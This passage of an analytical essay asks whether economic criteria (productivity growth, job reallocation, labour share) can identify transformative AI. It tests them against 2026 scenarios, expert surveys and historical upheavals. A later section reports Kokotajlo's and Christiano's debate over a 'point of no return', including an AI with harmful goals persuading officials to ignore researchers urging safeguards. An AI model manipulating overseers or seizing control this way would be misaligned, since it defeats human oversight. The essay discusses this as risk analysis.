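Growth might not stay high for that long. If AI came to do all cognitive work at the extreme scenario's 2030 gain of 80 log points, the model's formula implies that TFP would be about 30 per cent above its no-AI path. A decade of TFP growth at three times the model's normal rate would produce a gap of only about 22 per cent, so the economy could pass a ten-year test and then return to ordinary growth. To sustain faster growth, AI would have to keep getting better at tasks it already did or start doing physical work.

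### How much weight the scenarios can bear

Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 per cent of the economy's tasks and did a tenth of that work, or 1.4 per cent of all work. They consider the 14 per cent figure conservative. For the modest scenario, AI's share of work would have to grow roughly threefold by 2030, for the substantial one ninefold and for the extreme one more than twentyfold. All three scenarios assume smaller gains on each task than the 160 log points estimated from conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude.

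The researchers attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say that none can be ruled out today. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) also reports that the company isn't saying which future is more likely. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an online version of the model, lets readers enter their own assumptions. Anthropic published the work and also develops and sells AI, so it has a commercial interest in how powerful people expect AI to be. Some of the model's starting values also come from records of how people use Claude.

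The scenarios differ little until the end of 2027. Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two would show how quickly AI's capabilities, adoption and productivity gains were growing. These inputs are therefore more useful than GDP for telling the scenarios apart early on, especially if a recession or another shock distorts the economic data.

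The model leaves out several things that could change the results, and they don't all push in the same direction:

- **Robotics.** Robots able to do physical work would raise output further and lower the labour share. They would compete for the jobs that displaced office workers move into, so wages outside cognitive work might not rise by a third. The occupational index could even be smaller, because both groups would be losing work.
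- **Weak demand.** Laid-off workers spend less, which can cost other people their jobs. The model has no such spiral, so its growth may be too high and its unemployment too low. This is close to one of Moll and Imas's doubts about explosive growth, that someone has to buy the extra output.
- **Automated research.** A larger economy pays for more research in the model, but the research doesn't improve AI. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 per cent above its no-AI path in 2030. Korinek and colleagues call this effect a likely lower bound, so growth could be higher.
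- **Better old machines.** Machines don't improve at the tasks they already did before 2024. Allowing for that would raise growth and support the labour share, because cheaper machine work makes the remaining human work more valuable.
- **Lost experience.** Someone who changes occupation immediately earns the full wage in the new one. Displaced workers who change occupation usually take a substantial pay cut, so the model is probably too kind to them.

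The omission of automated research matters most for the 30 per cent test. The model can't produce a growth explosion, so its failure to reach 30 per cent is weak evidence that AI couldn't cause one.

### What American adults expect

Korinek and colleagues also had the polling company Morning Consult survey 10,980 American adults in August 2026 to find out which scenario the public's beliefs resemble. The survey asked when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would take to find a job in a new occupation. It didn't ask for GDP forecasts.

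Respondents disagreed about what AI would be able to do. Thirty-nine per cent expected it to make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030, and 40 per cent thought it never would. The median respondent expected AI to match professionals at six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only two-fifths of what it could do.

Korinek and colleagues ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered every part. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 per cent above the no-AI path, growth of 5.3 per cent and a labour share of 57.2 per cent. For the middle half of respondents, the gain in GDP ranged from 3 to 19 per cent. The typical American's beliefs about AI therefore imply a boom that meets none of the four criteria by 2030.

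Even that may overstate what people expect. For workers in cognitive occupations, the list of eight tasks implied that AI could do 71 per cent of knowledge work by 2030. But when these workers were asked about their own jobs, their median answer was 27 per cent of working hours.

### Capable AI with ordinary growth

A survey of specialists shows much more clearly how a test of AI's abilities can give a different result from a test of growth. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The respondents assigned probabilities to three levels of AI capability by 2030 and then forecast the economy under each.

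In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that would take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI can do the task as cheaply and reliably as a person.

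The rapid scenario would almost certainly meet Karnofsky's jobs-and-wages description. Yet economists who supposed it had happened still expected growth of only about 3.5 per cent a year by mid-century:

| Economists' median forecast | Recent level | 2030 | 2030 if rapid | 2050 | 2050 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, five-year average | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| TFP growth, five-year average | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
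| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |

These changes would be large but slow. The fall in participation under rapid progress would include about 10 million lost jobs that Karger and colleagues attribute to AI, and wealth would be more concentrated than at any time since the late 1930s. But the labour share would fall by ten points over 25 years, or four points a decade, which is about the same pace as since 2000.

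The economists also forecast that, with rapid AI progress, care and service jobs would grow from 46 to 57 per cent of the labour force by 2050, blue-collar jobs would shrink from 13 to 8 per cent, and white-collar jobs would stay at about 20 per cent. With the remaining categories included, the reallocation index is roughly 13 points, or 5 a decade. White-collar workers fare far better in this forecast than in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, where more than a fifth of cognitive jobs disappear in under four years.

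The other groups gave similar probabilities but often expected more growth. In the table, "AI experts" combines the people from AI companies and the policy researchers:

| Group | Probability of slow / moderate / rapid progress | Growth by 2030 if rapid | Growth by 2050 if rapid | Participation in 2050 if rapid | Richest tenth's wealth share in 2050 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39 / 47 / 14% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 55% | 80% |
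| AI experts | 38 / 46 / 16% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 54% | 80% |
| Superforecasters | 45 / 42 / 13% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 55% | 75% |
| General public | 41 / 41 / 18% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 58% | 80% |

In their written explanations, economists most often argued that firms would take a long time to use what AI could do, as they had with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and political unrest.

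Simple arithmetic supports them. With rapid progress, the economists expect AI to assist with 62 per cent of working hours by 2050. Even if AI raised productivity in those hours by the extreme scenario's 80 log points, the TFP gain would be about 0.6 × 0.62 × 0.8, or 30 log points. Spread over 25 years, that is 1.2 points a year, close to the difference between the economists' rapid and slow forecasts for 2050. The total gain is as large as the gain from AI doing all cognitive work in the Anthropic Institute's model, but it comes too gradually to look revolutionary in any one decade.

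The same calculation works less well for the next few years. The economists expect the share of hours that AI assists with to rise from 3 to 24 per cent by 2030 if progress is rapid. With a gain of 80 log points in each assisted hour, this would add about 2 points a year to TFP growth, but their forecast of TFP growth is only one point higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. They must also expect smaller gains in each hour, or other problems that offset the gains.

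There are good reasons to think their forecasts are too low. The comparison with electricity may not hold for AI that could help design its own installation and train its own users. If AI were far more capable than people at the same price, companies that left it unused for twenty years would give up enormous profits. And if AI can do research, its effect isn't obviously limited to 62 per cent of hours, because new discoveries don't depend on how many people use a chatbot.

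Karger and colleagues also worry that the survey's prominent display of historical data led respondents to rely too heavily on the past. The economists who took part were younger and less often cited than those invited, and only two came from the list of well-known economists. Reweighting by experience and region, however, made little difference to the growth forecasts.

In February 2026, the month the survey ended, the median economist in a separate panel gave the rapid scenario a 20 per cent chance, twice the figure in the main survey. But the panel's median forecast for growth by 2030 in that scenario was 3.0 per cent, slightly lower than in the main survey. Economists had apparently come to see rapid progress in AI as more likely without expecting it to bring more growth.

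This fits the study's wider finding about why economists disagree. Karger and colleagues found that differing views about the economy within a given scenario explained 16 per cent of the variation in growth forecasts for 2030, while differing views about which scenario would happen explained 0.3 per cent. Most of the rest was each person's own uncertainty. Cunningham, by contrast, had concluded that most disagreement was about how capable AI would become. The percentages may exaggerate the gap between the two sources of disagreement, since two people can both imagine "rapid" progress and have quite different machines in mind. Still, the finding suggests that evidence of highly capable AI wouldn't settle the argument about growth.

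### Two mixed outcomes

The Anthropic Institute's equations can also produce combinations that are not in any of its three main scenarios. For example, AI could have the reach, adoption and gain of the extreme scenario but always work alongside a person, which means setting automation to zero. If displaced workers find new jobs at once, the equations then put GDP in 2030 about 21 per cent above the no-AI path, with growth of 11 or 12 per cent a year. TFP growth is still about 7 per cent, but the labour share falls only from 60 to 59 per cent.

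The opposite can happen when AI is only moderately productive but replaces nearly everyone it could have assisted. Korinek and colleagues describe such a case in a footnote. AI has the same reach, adoption and gain as in the substantial scenario, and 90 per cent of its work needs no worker. No new tasks appear, and extra capital is hard to obtain. By 2030, GDP is 7.2 per cent above the no-AI path, but labour income has fallen by an amount equal to 4.3 per cent of no-AI GDP, which leaves the labour share at about 52 per cent.

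| | AI assists everyone | AI replaces people for a small gain |
|---|---|---|
| TFP growth | About 7%: met | About 2%: not met |
| Occupational index by 2030 | About 4 points: not met | About 5 points: not met |
| Sectoral index by 2030 | Probably under 4 points: not met | Probably under 5 points: not met |
| Fall in labour share | 1 point: not met | 8 points: on course to be met |
| "Any" rule | Transformative | Transformative once the fall reaches ten points |
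| "All" rule | Not transformative | Not transformative |

The "all" rule seems to misclassify the economy where AI assists everyone. Output is growing fast enough to double in about six years, and workers as a group are 19 per cent better off than they would have been without AI. If that continued for a decade, it would be strange to deny that AI had transformed the economy just because workers such as accountants had kept their occupations and were still paid.

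The "any" rule works poorly for the other economy. Output would have to be 15 per cent above the no-AI path for workers to break even, and it is only about 7 per cent above. Their losses would be a serious political problem, since compensating cognitive workers would take 84 per cent of the gain in GDP. But a gain of that size doesn't resemble the result of an industrial revolution.

Requiring faster growth plus any one of the other criteria wouldn't help, because it would still exclude the economy where AI assists everyone. A growth test alone classifies both cases more sensibly. The remaining criteria are better measures of who gains and who has to change jobs than of how large the transition is.

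## Testing the criteria on earlier economic upheavals

Karnofsky compared AI with the industrial revolution, so the industrial revolution should meet any useful set of criteria. Historians usually date Britain's to about 1760–1830, and they have reconstructed enough statistics to test all four criteria. The ten-year benchmarks are the same as before: TFP growth at three times its normal rate, reallocation of 15 percentage points between sectors and 10 between occupations, and a 10-point fall in the labour share.

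### Growth in Britain after 1760

Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, calculated these annual growth rates from a Bank of England dataset:

| | Output | Output per hour | TFP | TFP growth relative to 1700–60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–60 | 0.67% | 0.25% | 0.15% | – |
| 1760–80 | 0.85% | −0.01% | 0.05% | 0.3 times |
| 1780–1800 | 1.48% | 0.46% | 0.27% | 1.8 times |
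| 1800–30 | 1.62% | 0.29% | 0.19% | 1.3 times |
| 1830–56 | 2.36% | 1.11% | 0.46% | 3.1 times |
| 1856–73 | 2.38% | 2.06% | 1.34% | 8.9 times |

In the classic period, TFP growth never reached twice its earlier rate. It slightly exceeded three times that rate in 1830–56, more than sixty years after James Watt patented his steam engine. No period comes close to 3.3 per cent a year, the threshold for a threefold increase in the United States today.

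Growth in single decades was no more impressive. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, gives output per worker every ten years from 1770 to 1860. Output per worker fell in the 1810s and rose fastest in the 1830s, by 15 per cent. Output per hour in the United States has risen by more than that since the end of 2019, in less than seven years.

The narrow pass after 1830 also depends on the baseline. An economist in 1856 might have compared growth in the latest period with the average from 1700 to 1830, and would have found it 2.8 times as high. Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, find that trend growth in output per person was zero before the 1660s and then accelerated twice, once before the industrial revolution and once after it. So "normal" growth was quite new in 1760, and any growth would be an infinite multiple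 of the zero trend before the 1660s.

Revisions to the data matter even more. In the early 1980s, the standard estimates put TFP growth at 0.2 per cent a year in 1761–1800 and 1.3 per cent in 1801–30, 6.5 times as fast. The industrial revolution would have passed a fivefold test on those figures, but it fails a threefold test on current ones, mainly because Crafts and another economic historian, Knick Harley, found that earlier researchers had adjusted incomes with an unsuitable price index and overestimated the growth of output.

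*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) estimates productivity from wages and population instead of output data. When land is fixed and methods don't change, each extra worker adds less, so wages fall as the population grows. The Black Death killed a large part of the workforce and wages rose, which shows how strongly population affects wages. Given that relationship, productivity must have risen in any period when wages did better than population growth would predict. The paper finds no productivity growth before 1600, about 2 per cent a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5 per cent a decade from 1810 to 1860.

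That is an acceleration of two and a half times. But the estimate leaves out the large change that came when coal freed the economy from depending on land for energy. If Bouscasse and colleagues hold the importance of land constant, the same wage and population data imply productivity growth of 3 per cent a decade before the break and 16 per cent after it, more than five times as fast. Whether the industrial revolution passes the productivity test therefore depends on whether escaping a shortage of land counts as productivity growth.

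### Farmers, spinners and weavers

Most of the movement out of farming that people associate with the industrial revolution happened before it. Shaw-Taylor (2024), in *How important was agriculture before and during the Industrial Revolution?*, reports estimates from parish registers and over a million wills and inventories, corrected because farmers were twenty times as likely as labourers to leave such records. Farming employed 64 per cent of men in England and Wales in 1601, 47 per cent in 1701, 42 per cent in 1813–20 and 28 per cent in 1851.

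That last drop is about 4 percentage points a decade, roughly a quarter of the sectoral benchmark. In the older estimates for the whole workforce, farming's share is lower but falls at a similar speed.

According to Shaw-Taylor (2025), in *When did England and Wales industrialise?*, 43 per cent of men already made physical products in 1701, including village blacksmiths and weavers working at home, and the share was virtually the same in 1900. Before 1750 the country could increase industrial output only by employing more men in industry. Factories then raised output per worker so much that industry could grow without a larger share of the workforce. This pattern is close to the calculation with an elasticity of one, in which a sector's output multiplies and nobody changes sector. There was still a great deal of movement within Britain, because textile work left the south and east for the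 northern coalfields.

Occupations are harder to judge because the male records leave out the people who suffered the largest loss. *Technological Unemployment in the British Industrial Revolution* (Schneider, 2024) estimates that hand spinning employed up to 8 per cent of the whole population around 1770, just before machines replaced it. Most spinners were women and children. *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, also by Schneider, reports the results of a Poor Law survey that asked parishes about women's work in the early 1830s. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied, 14 per cent had no work for women, and 34 per cent had little or only irregular work.

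If half the population worked, spinners were up to 16 per cent of all workers, and the loss of their jobs within ten years would have met the occupational benchmark by itself. Spread over forty years, the loss is about 4 percentage points a decade, or less if many spun only part-time. The industrial revolution probably fails this test too, though nobody has the figures to confirm this.

Crafts cites estimates that the number of handloom weavers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, because machines had made yarn cheap but weaving was still done by hand. Power looms then cut the number to 43,000 by 1850. Weavers' weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805, then fell back to 75 pence by 1830. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) uses the cotton workers as its example of what is missed by looking only at the long-run rise in living standards.

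After 1820, the number of weavers fell by about 44 per cent per decade, far faster than retirement alone could explain. But in a workforce of six million or more, that adds only about one point per decade to the occupational index. In 1805, during the earlier boom in weaving, machines seemed to be good for weavers, which is also a reason not to read too much into growing employment in an occupation that AI now assists.

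### Wages, profits and rents

The best-known evidence on income is in *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009), which found that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Over the same decades the rate of profit rose from about 10 to about 20 per cent. Friedrich Engels had described industrialists growing rich while workers stayed poor, and Allen thinks this description was largely right for the period before 1840.

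In Allen's model, new technology raises the demand for machinery and buildings, but only people with property save, so capital stays scarce and earns a high return. The high profits pay for more investment, and by the middle of the nineteenth century the supply of capital has caught up with demand and wages start to rise in line with output. The delay in wage growth is much like the one in Trammell and Korinek's model, except that in Britain it lasted two generations.

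No decade meets the benchmark, even on Allen's figures. The labour share in his data falls from about 56 per cent in 1800 to 44 per cent in 1860, and the largest drop in any ten years is just under 6 points.

Crafts disputes that the labour share fell at all. A change in the share depends on whether wages grow faster than output per worker:

new labour share = old labour share × growth in real wages ÷ growth in output per worker

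Calculating a share of income requires adjusting wages for the prices of what the economy produces. Allen had to adjust them for the cost of living because suitable output prices weren't yet available. Output prices and the cost of living diverged as British exports such as cotton cloth became much cheaper.

In Crafts's figures, the choice of price index determines whether the labour share rose or fell between 1800 and 1840. Output per worker grew by 26 per cent over that period. The same wages grew by 16 per cent when adjusted for the cost of living, and by 34 per cent when adjusted for output prices. Starting from 55.8 per cent, the labour share would have fallen to 51 per cent by 1840 using the cost of living, or risen to 59 per cent using output prices.

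Crafts seems to have the stronger case on the labour share, since he uses the appropriate prices and most other estimates agree with him. But Allen's point about living standards largely holds. By 1840 workers could buy only 27 per cent more than in 1770, while output per worker had risen by 44 per cent.

It is less clear whether technology was to blame. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the stagnation to rapid population growth. Crafts estimates that this growth would have cut real wages by about 25 per cent by 1820 in an earlier economy. Real wages actually rose by 12 per cent, leaving workers nearly 50 per cent better off than they would have been under that estimate. This comparison overstates the benefit of the new technology if industrial jobs contributed to the population growth.

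Crafts estimates that capital's share of income rose from 17 to 31 per cent between 1770 and 1860, while landowners' share fell from 22 to 9 per cent. A criterion based only on the labour share would miss this large redistribution.

### The same effect in less time

In its classic period, then, the industrial revolution fails the productivity, sectoral and income tests, and probably the occupational one. Defenders of the criteria can reply that AI should match the revolution's total effect rather than its pace, and do so in ten years. That sounds reasonable, but the required growth depends on when the industrial revolution ended:

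| End date | Total effect | Growth needed to match it in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1856 | British TFP up 27% since 1760 | TFP: 2.4% a year |
| 1873 | British TFP up 60% since 1760 | TFP: 4.8% a year |
| 2000 | World income per person up 33-fold since 1800 | Income per person: 42% a year |

The 1856 version requires less than the threefold TFP threshold, and the version that runs to 2000 requires more than Davidson's explosive growth. TFP growth of 3.3 per cent a year for a decade would match Britain's total TFP growth between 1760 and about 1862. By that comparison, the threefold threshold looks much more demanding than it does beside 30 per cent growth.

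The reply also adds a requirement about speed to Karnofsky's definition. Suppose AI reproduced the British figures decade by decade, starting now. It would be hard to deny that the result was comparable to the industrial revolution, but it would fail every ten-year test. The agricultural revolution would do even worse, because it took thousands of years. Muehlhauser noted in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that Open Philanthropy did not expect the full effect to show up quickly.

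The speed of a transition matters. Handloom weavers, for example, would have had an easier time if their trade had declined over sixty years instead of thirty. But a slow transition can be just as large as a fast one, so speed should be measured separately from size.

### A war, a catch-up and a pandemic

Other upheavals pass some of the tests, although few people would compare them with the industrial revolution.

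US real output grew by about 14 per cent a year between 1939 and 1944, according to government figures. Under terms like those of MacAskill's bet with Moll, the side expecting explosive growth would have won in 1942. The armed forces grew from under 1 per cent of the labour force to about 17 per cent, enough to meet the sectoral and occupational benchmarks if soldiering counts as an industry and an occupation. Estimates of wartime TFP vary, partly because tanks had no ordinary market price. The labour share changed by only a few percentage points.

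China's output grew by nearly 10 per cent a year for three decades after its economic reforms began in 1978, according to official statistics. Farming's share of employment fell from about 49 to 31 per cent between 2003 and 2013. Common estimates of total factor productivity growth are around 3 per cent a year, though some are much lower. Labour's share of income, as officially measured, fell by roughly ten percentage points between the mid-1990s and 2007, partly because statisticians changed how they treated the self-employed.

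In the spring of 2020, American employers cut about 22 million payroll jobs in two months, nearly as many as the 24 million moves that would meet the sectoral benchmark. But the index rose by only about 5 points because nearly every sector shrank at once. Productivity rose because many of the lost jobs were in restaurants and similar services, where output per hour is low. Payrolls had recovered by mid-2022. The episode would count as transformative only under a test based on job losses.

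| | Productivity | Sectors | Occupations | Labour share | Clause that would exclude it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1760–1830 | Not met | Not met | Probably not met | Not met | – |
| United States, 1939–44 | Output grew 14% a year; TFP disputed | Met | Met | Not met | The effect must last |
| China since 1978 | Close | Met | Met | Close | Growth must be at the world frontier |
| United States, 2020 | Not met over ten years | Not met | Not met over ten years | Not met | New technology must be the cause |

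Anyone who wants the criteria to give the expected answers has to add the clauses in the last column. They are not equally defensible.

**The effect must last.** The word "transition" implies arriving somewhere new. This criterion would exclude the American wartime boom, because output fell by about 12 per cent in 1946 and most of the soldiers went home. It would also exclude the pandemic shock of 2020. It doesn't exclude everything about the war, which left behind nuclear weapons and electronic computers. Output in 1949 was also still about 70 per cent above its 1939 level, though much of that rise was recovery from the Depression. Nobody could have applied the criterion in 1944, because it was too early to know which changes would last.

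**Growth must be at the world frontier.** China was mostly adopting technology that richer countries already had. France and West Germany did the same after the Second World War, and Crafts puts their TFP growth between 1950 and 1973 at about 4 per cent a year, which is above 3.3 per cent for 23 years. A frontier clause keeps the test from counting this kind of growth as a new source of progress.

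The clause is hard to justify as a condition on size, though. Most countries went through the industrial revolution by catching up, so the clause would exclude much of the 33-fold rise in world income that makes the event so important. It would also exclude AI that brought poor countries up to today's rich-country incomes in fifteen years if rich countries grew no faster, even though such AI would surely be transformative.

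**New technology must be the cause.** Karnofsky's definition already contains a version of this requirement, because AI has to precipitate the transition. The requirement excludes China's growth more convincingly than the frontier clause does, since reforms and existing technology explain most of that growth. It also excludes the job losses of 2020, which a virus caused. If a failure of AI systems closed offices for three months, however, AI would be the cause, and only the requirement of a lasting effect would exclude the episode.

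Proving that a technology caused an economic upheaval is difficult. By Crafts's estimates, steam added only 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of labour productivity before 1830. Its largest contribution, 0.41 points a year, came in 1850–70, about a century after Watt's first work on the engine. An economist who used growth accounting in 1830 to look for the cause of the industrial revolution would have dismissed steam power.

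### Electricity and the industrial revolution

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone make a lasting effect part of the definition. They require change to be "practically irreversible", meaning that no motivated group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources. They then sort AI by how broad and how extreme its effects are:

- Narrowly transformative AI irreversibly changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
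- Transformative AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did.
- Radically transformative AI is also extreme enough to change the usual measures of human progress radically, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

Irreversibility alone is too weak a criterion. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mention the QWERTY keyboard, which has survived since the 1870s and is very unlikely to disappear, but hardly transformed anything. They also consider breadth and extremity, which are needed to exclude such cases, but give no figure for either.

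Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "radically transformative" for what Karnofsky calls "transformative". AI that had the same effect as electricity would meet their definition of "transformative" but not his. Muehlhauser places even the two world wars and the later "industrial revolutions" well below his standard.

Other writers set intermediate or lower thresholds. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, takes both revolutions as loose benchmarks but requires only significant, irreversible changes that affect all of society. Electricity seems to qualify. Some economists use the term even more loosely. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios for "transformative AI" include one in which AI raises GDP by only 1.6 per cent by 2030. The threefold TFP threshold is stricter, since a productivity boost the size of electricity's would not meet it.

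So two people can agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether AI will be transformative. They could avoid most of that confusion by saying "comparable to electricity" or "comparable to the industrial revolution" instead.

### A gap or a scale

Growth rates show no natural gap between a large effect and a transformative one. British TFP growth since 1700 has ranged from slightly below zero to 2.4 per cent a year, with many values in between. TFP grew fastest in 1950–73, not during the industrial revolution. Only two transitions on Karnofsky's scale are accepted, too few to show where a boundary lies.

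The industrial revolution differed from earlier golden ages because growth continued. Bouscasse and colleagues calculate that in earlier economies, modest productivity growth could keep wages high for centuries before population growth brought them down again. In 1800, Britain could have been at the start of another such temporary episode.

A change in what limits production is a better candidate for a natural boundary. Korinek argues in a 2024 research summary that land was the bottleneck before the industrial revolution, because the population could grow to fill whatever land there was. Afterwards, machines could be reproduced and labour became the scarce factor, which is why wages eventually rose so much. AI that could do all human work would make labour reproducible too, so labour would no longer be the bottleneck.

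Historical data give this idea some support. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a 10 per cent increase in land would have raised output by about 5.4 per cent before 1760, but by only 2.9 per cent in 1860. This decline is a much clearer sign of a new kind of economy than the modest acceleration in productivity they also estimate. But it took a century, so no single date marks Britain's transition.

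A test that required an equivalent change for labour would be very hard to meet. In competitive markets, the effect of extra labour on output roughly equals the labour share, so halving that effect would mean halving the share, from about 60 to 30 per cent. The economy in which AI assists everyone would not qualify, because its labour share barely moves, although it would count as transformative under a growth test.

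Karnofsky's wording is about the size of the transition, which favours the growth test in that case. Checking whether labour is still a bottleneck is more useful for predicting whether fast growth will last. Growth will probably slow once AI has raised each worker's output as far as it can if production still depends on labour as much as before, but a decade of fast growth is more likely to continue if that dependence is falling quickly.

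## Transformations that economic criteria would miss or record late

All four criteria measure what AI has already done to an economy. By the time growth is fast enough to meet one, people may be unable to influence how the transition turns out. Some transitions might also barely affect growth.

### Kokotajlo's argument against GDP

Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), argues that economic growth is a poor way to date AI's arrival. Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, was objecting partly to definitions like Cotra's, which requires a tenfold acceleration in growth. His argument runs as follows:

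1. The date that matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI.
2. Faster growth would be an effect of AI's abilities, and would come some time after AI acquired them.
3. A point of no return would also be an effect of AI's abilities, with a delay of its own.
4. The abilities needed for each may differ, and so may the delays.
5. The point of no return could therefore come years before growth speeds up, or years after.

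Someone who mainly wants to know how much richer people will become can reject the starting point. But losing control of the future to AI would surely be a transition as large as Karnofsky's definition requires, so a test that missed it would have a serious gap.

Most of the disagreement is about how far apart the two dates could be. Kokotajlo gives several reasons why power might shift before output does. New abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems, and an AI that costs $1 million a day could advise a political faction but couldn't profitably replace an office worker. Faster growth also requires new products, factories and chip plants, which take time to build, while power can shift quickly, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI off the market. An AI with harmful goals might not need to seize power openly if it could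 persuade officials to ignore the few researchers asking for more safeguards.

He also points out that Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, when world output still seemed to be on its ancient trend. This example is weaker than it looks, because disease and local allies were responsible for much of the conquest of Mexico, and most of Africa and Asia was still independent in 1700. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy, and he doesn't claim that the point of no return must come first.

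### Christiano's reply

In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano says that weaker AI will have radically transformed the world before anyone builds very powerful AI. He expects this to show in economic growth, and predicts that the world economy will double over some four-year period (about 19 per cent growth a year) before it doubles in a single year. AI Impacts, a research group, also quotes him as predicting that an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year one, so growth of about 9 per cent a year would be an earlier warning.

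The post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple calculation in support. If AI can replace people perfectly, total output is human output plus AI output. The table holds human output constant and shows what happens before the first one-year doubling:

| Growth of AI output | AI output at the start of the doubling year, relative to human output | Rise in total output over the previous four years |
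|---|---|---|
| Triples each year | 100% | 98% |
| Grows tenfold each year | 12.5% | 12.5% |

In the first case, even slight growth in human output is enough for the economy to have doubled already, as Christiano predicts. In the second, the world gets little economic warning. The order of events therefore depends on whether AI output grows faster or slower than roughly threefold a year.

Another objection to Kokotajlo is that there are many more ways for AI to be economically useful than to cause a catastrophe, so some extra growth should come first. Kokotajlo replies that noticeably faster growth might require automating about 30 per cent of human tasks, and that those tasks could easily include enough to cause a point of no return. In a later comment on the forum version, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he reports that Christiano remained unconvinced. Christiano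 expected AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy each generation widely before a substantially better one appeared.

Evidence about prices and deployment would help settle this. Christiano's view would gain support if ordinary firms could soon afford each new ability and output rose quickly in the industries that used it. Kokotajlo's would gain support if the strongest systems stayed secret or expensive, or if AI determined the outcome of a war or an election while growth remained ordinary. Regulation could also keep growth slow even if AI is very capable. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* describes the view that governments will keep AI from improving things like housing and medicine unless AI is politically revolutionary.

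AI's abilities have advanced well ahead of output, which fits Kokotajlo's claim that the two can diverge. This doesn't refute Christiano's prediction, which is about the years just before output doubles in a single year, because those years may not have started yet.

### Science and surveillance without growth

Two of Karnofsky's three descriptions could also apply while all four criteria stayed flat.

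Economic criteria could be late to record AI that can do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that transforms the world. Suppose AI designs a cheap fusion reactor in 2028, but engineers need until 2040 to test it and build the first large plants. If researchers were 1 per cent of the workforce and AI replaced all of them in the meantime, the occupational index would rise by only about one point. Productivity growth, the mix of industries and the labour share would barely change before 2040.

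Ten-year economic tests would miss this case, but it isn't clear that anyone could apply Karnofsky's own description in time either. It requires that the technology "ultimately becomes widely credited" with driving the transition, which only later generations can judge.

The remaining description covers AI-centred technology such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time employees in 1989, roughly 1 per cent of the workforce, and still could not watch everyone. AI that could interpret every call, message and camera feed might let a government prevent organised opposition indefinitely. The system could cost less than that force did, and production and employment could continue much as before.

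Karnofsky says that whether a leap in surveillance would count as transformative depends on what it led to. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would presumably qualify, while better policing in one country would not. Weapons could also make up only a small share of the economy. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, less than 1 per cent of one year's American output at the time.

### Abilities and output in 2026

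AI's recent progress in mathematics and software is much easier to see than its effect on the economy. In a Federal Reserve paper, Carollo and colleagues cite the apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize, as an example of AI speeding up research. Yet they find only small effects on productivity.

The evaluator METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. In November 2026 METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, models would reach a 40-hour working week in about two months. In July 2026, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*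 (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) projected that this would happen "within years".

Soto and colleagues also compared labour productivity in industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI. Productivity seems to grow faster in the more exposed industries, but the trends in all three groups have been fairly consistent over time. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, reports that Goldman Sachs similarly found no meaningful relationship across the whole economy, but gains of about 30 per cent in two specific uses.

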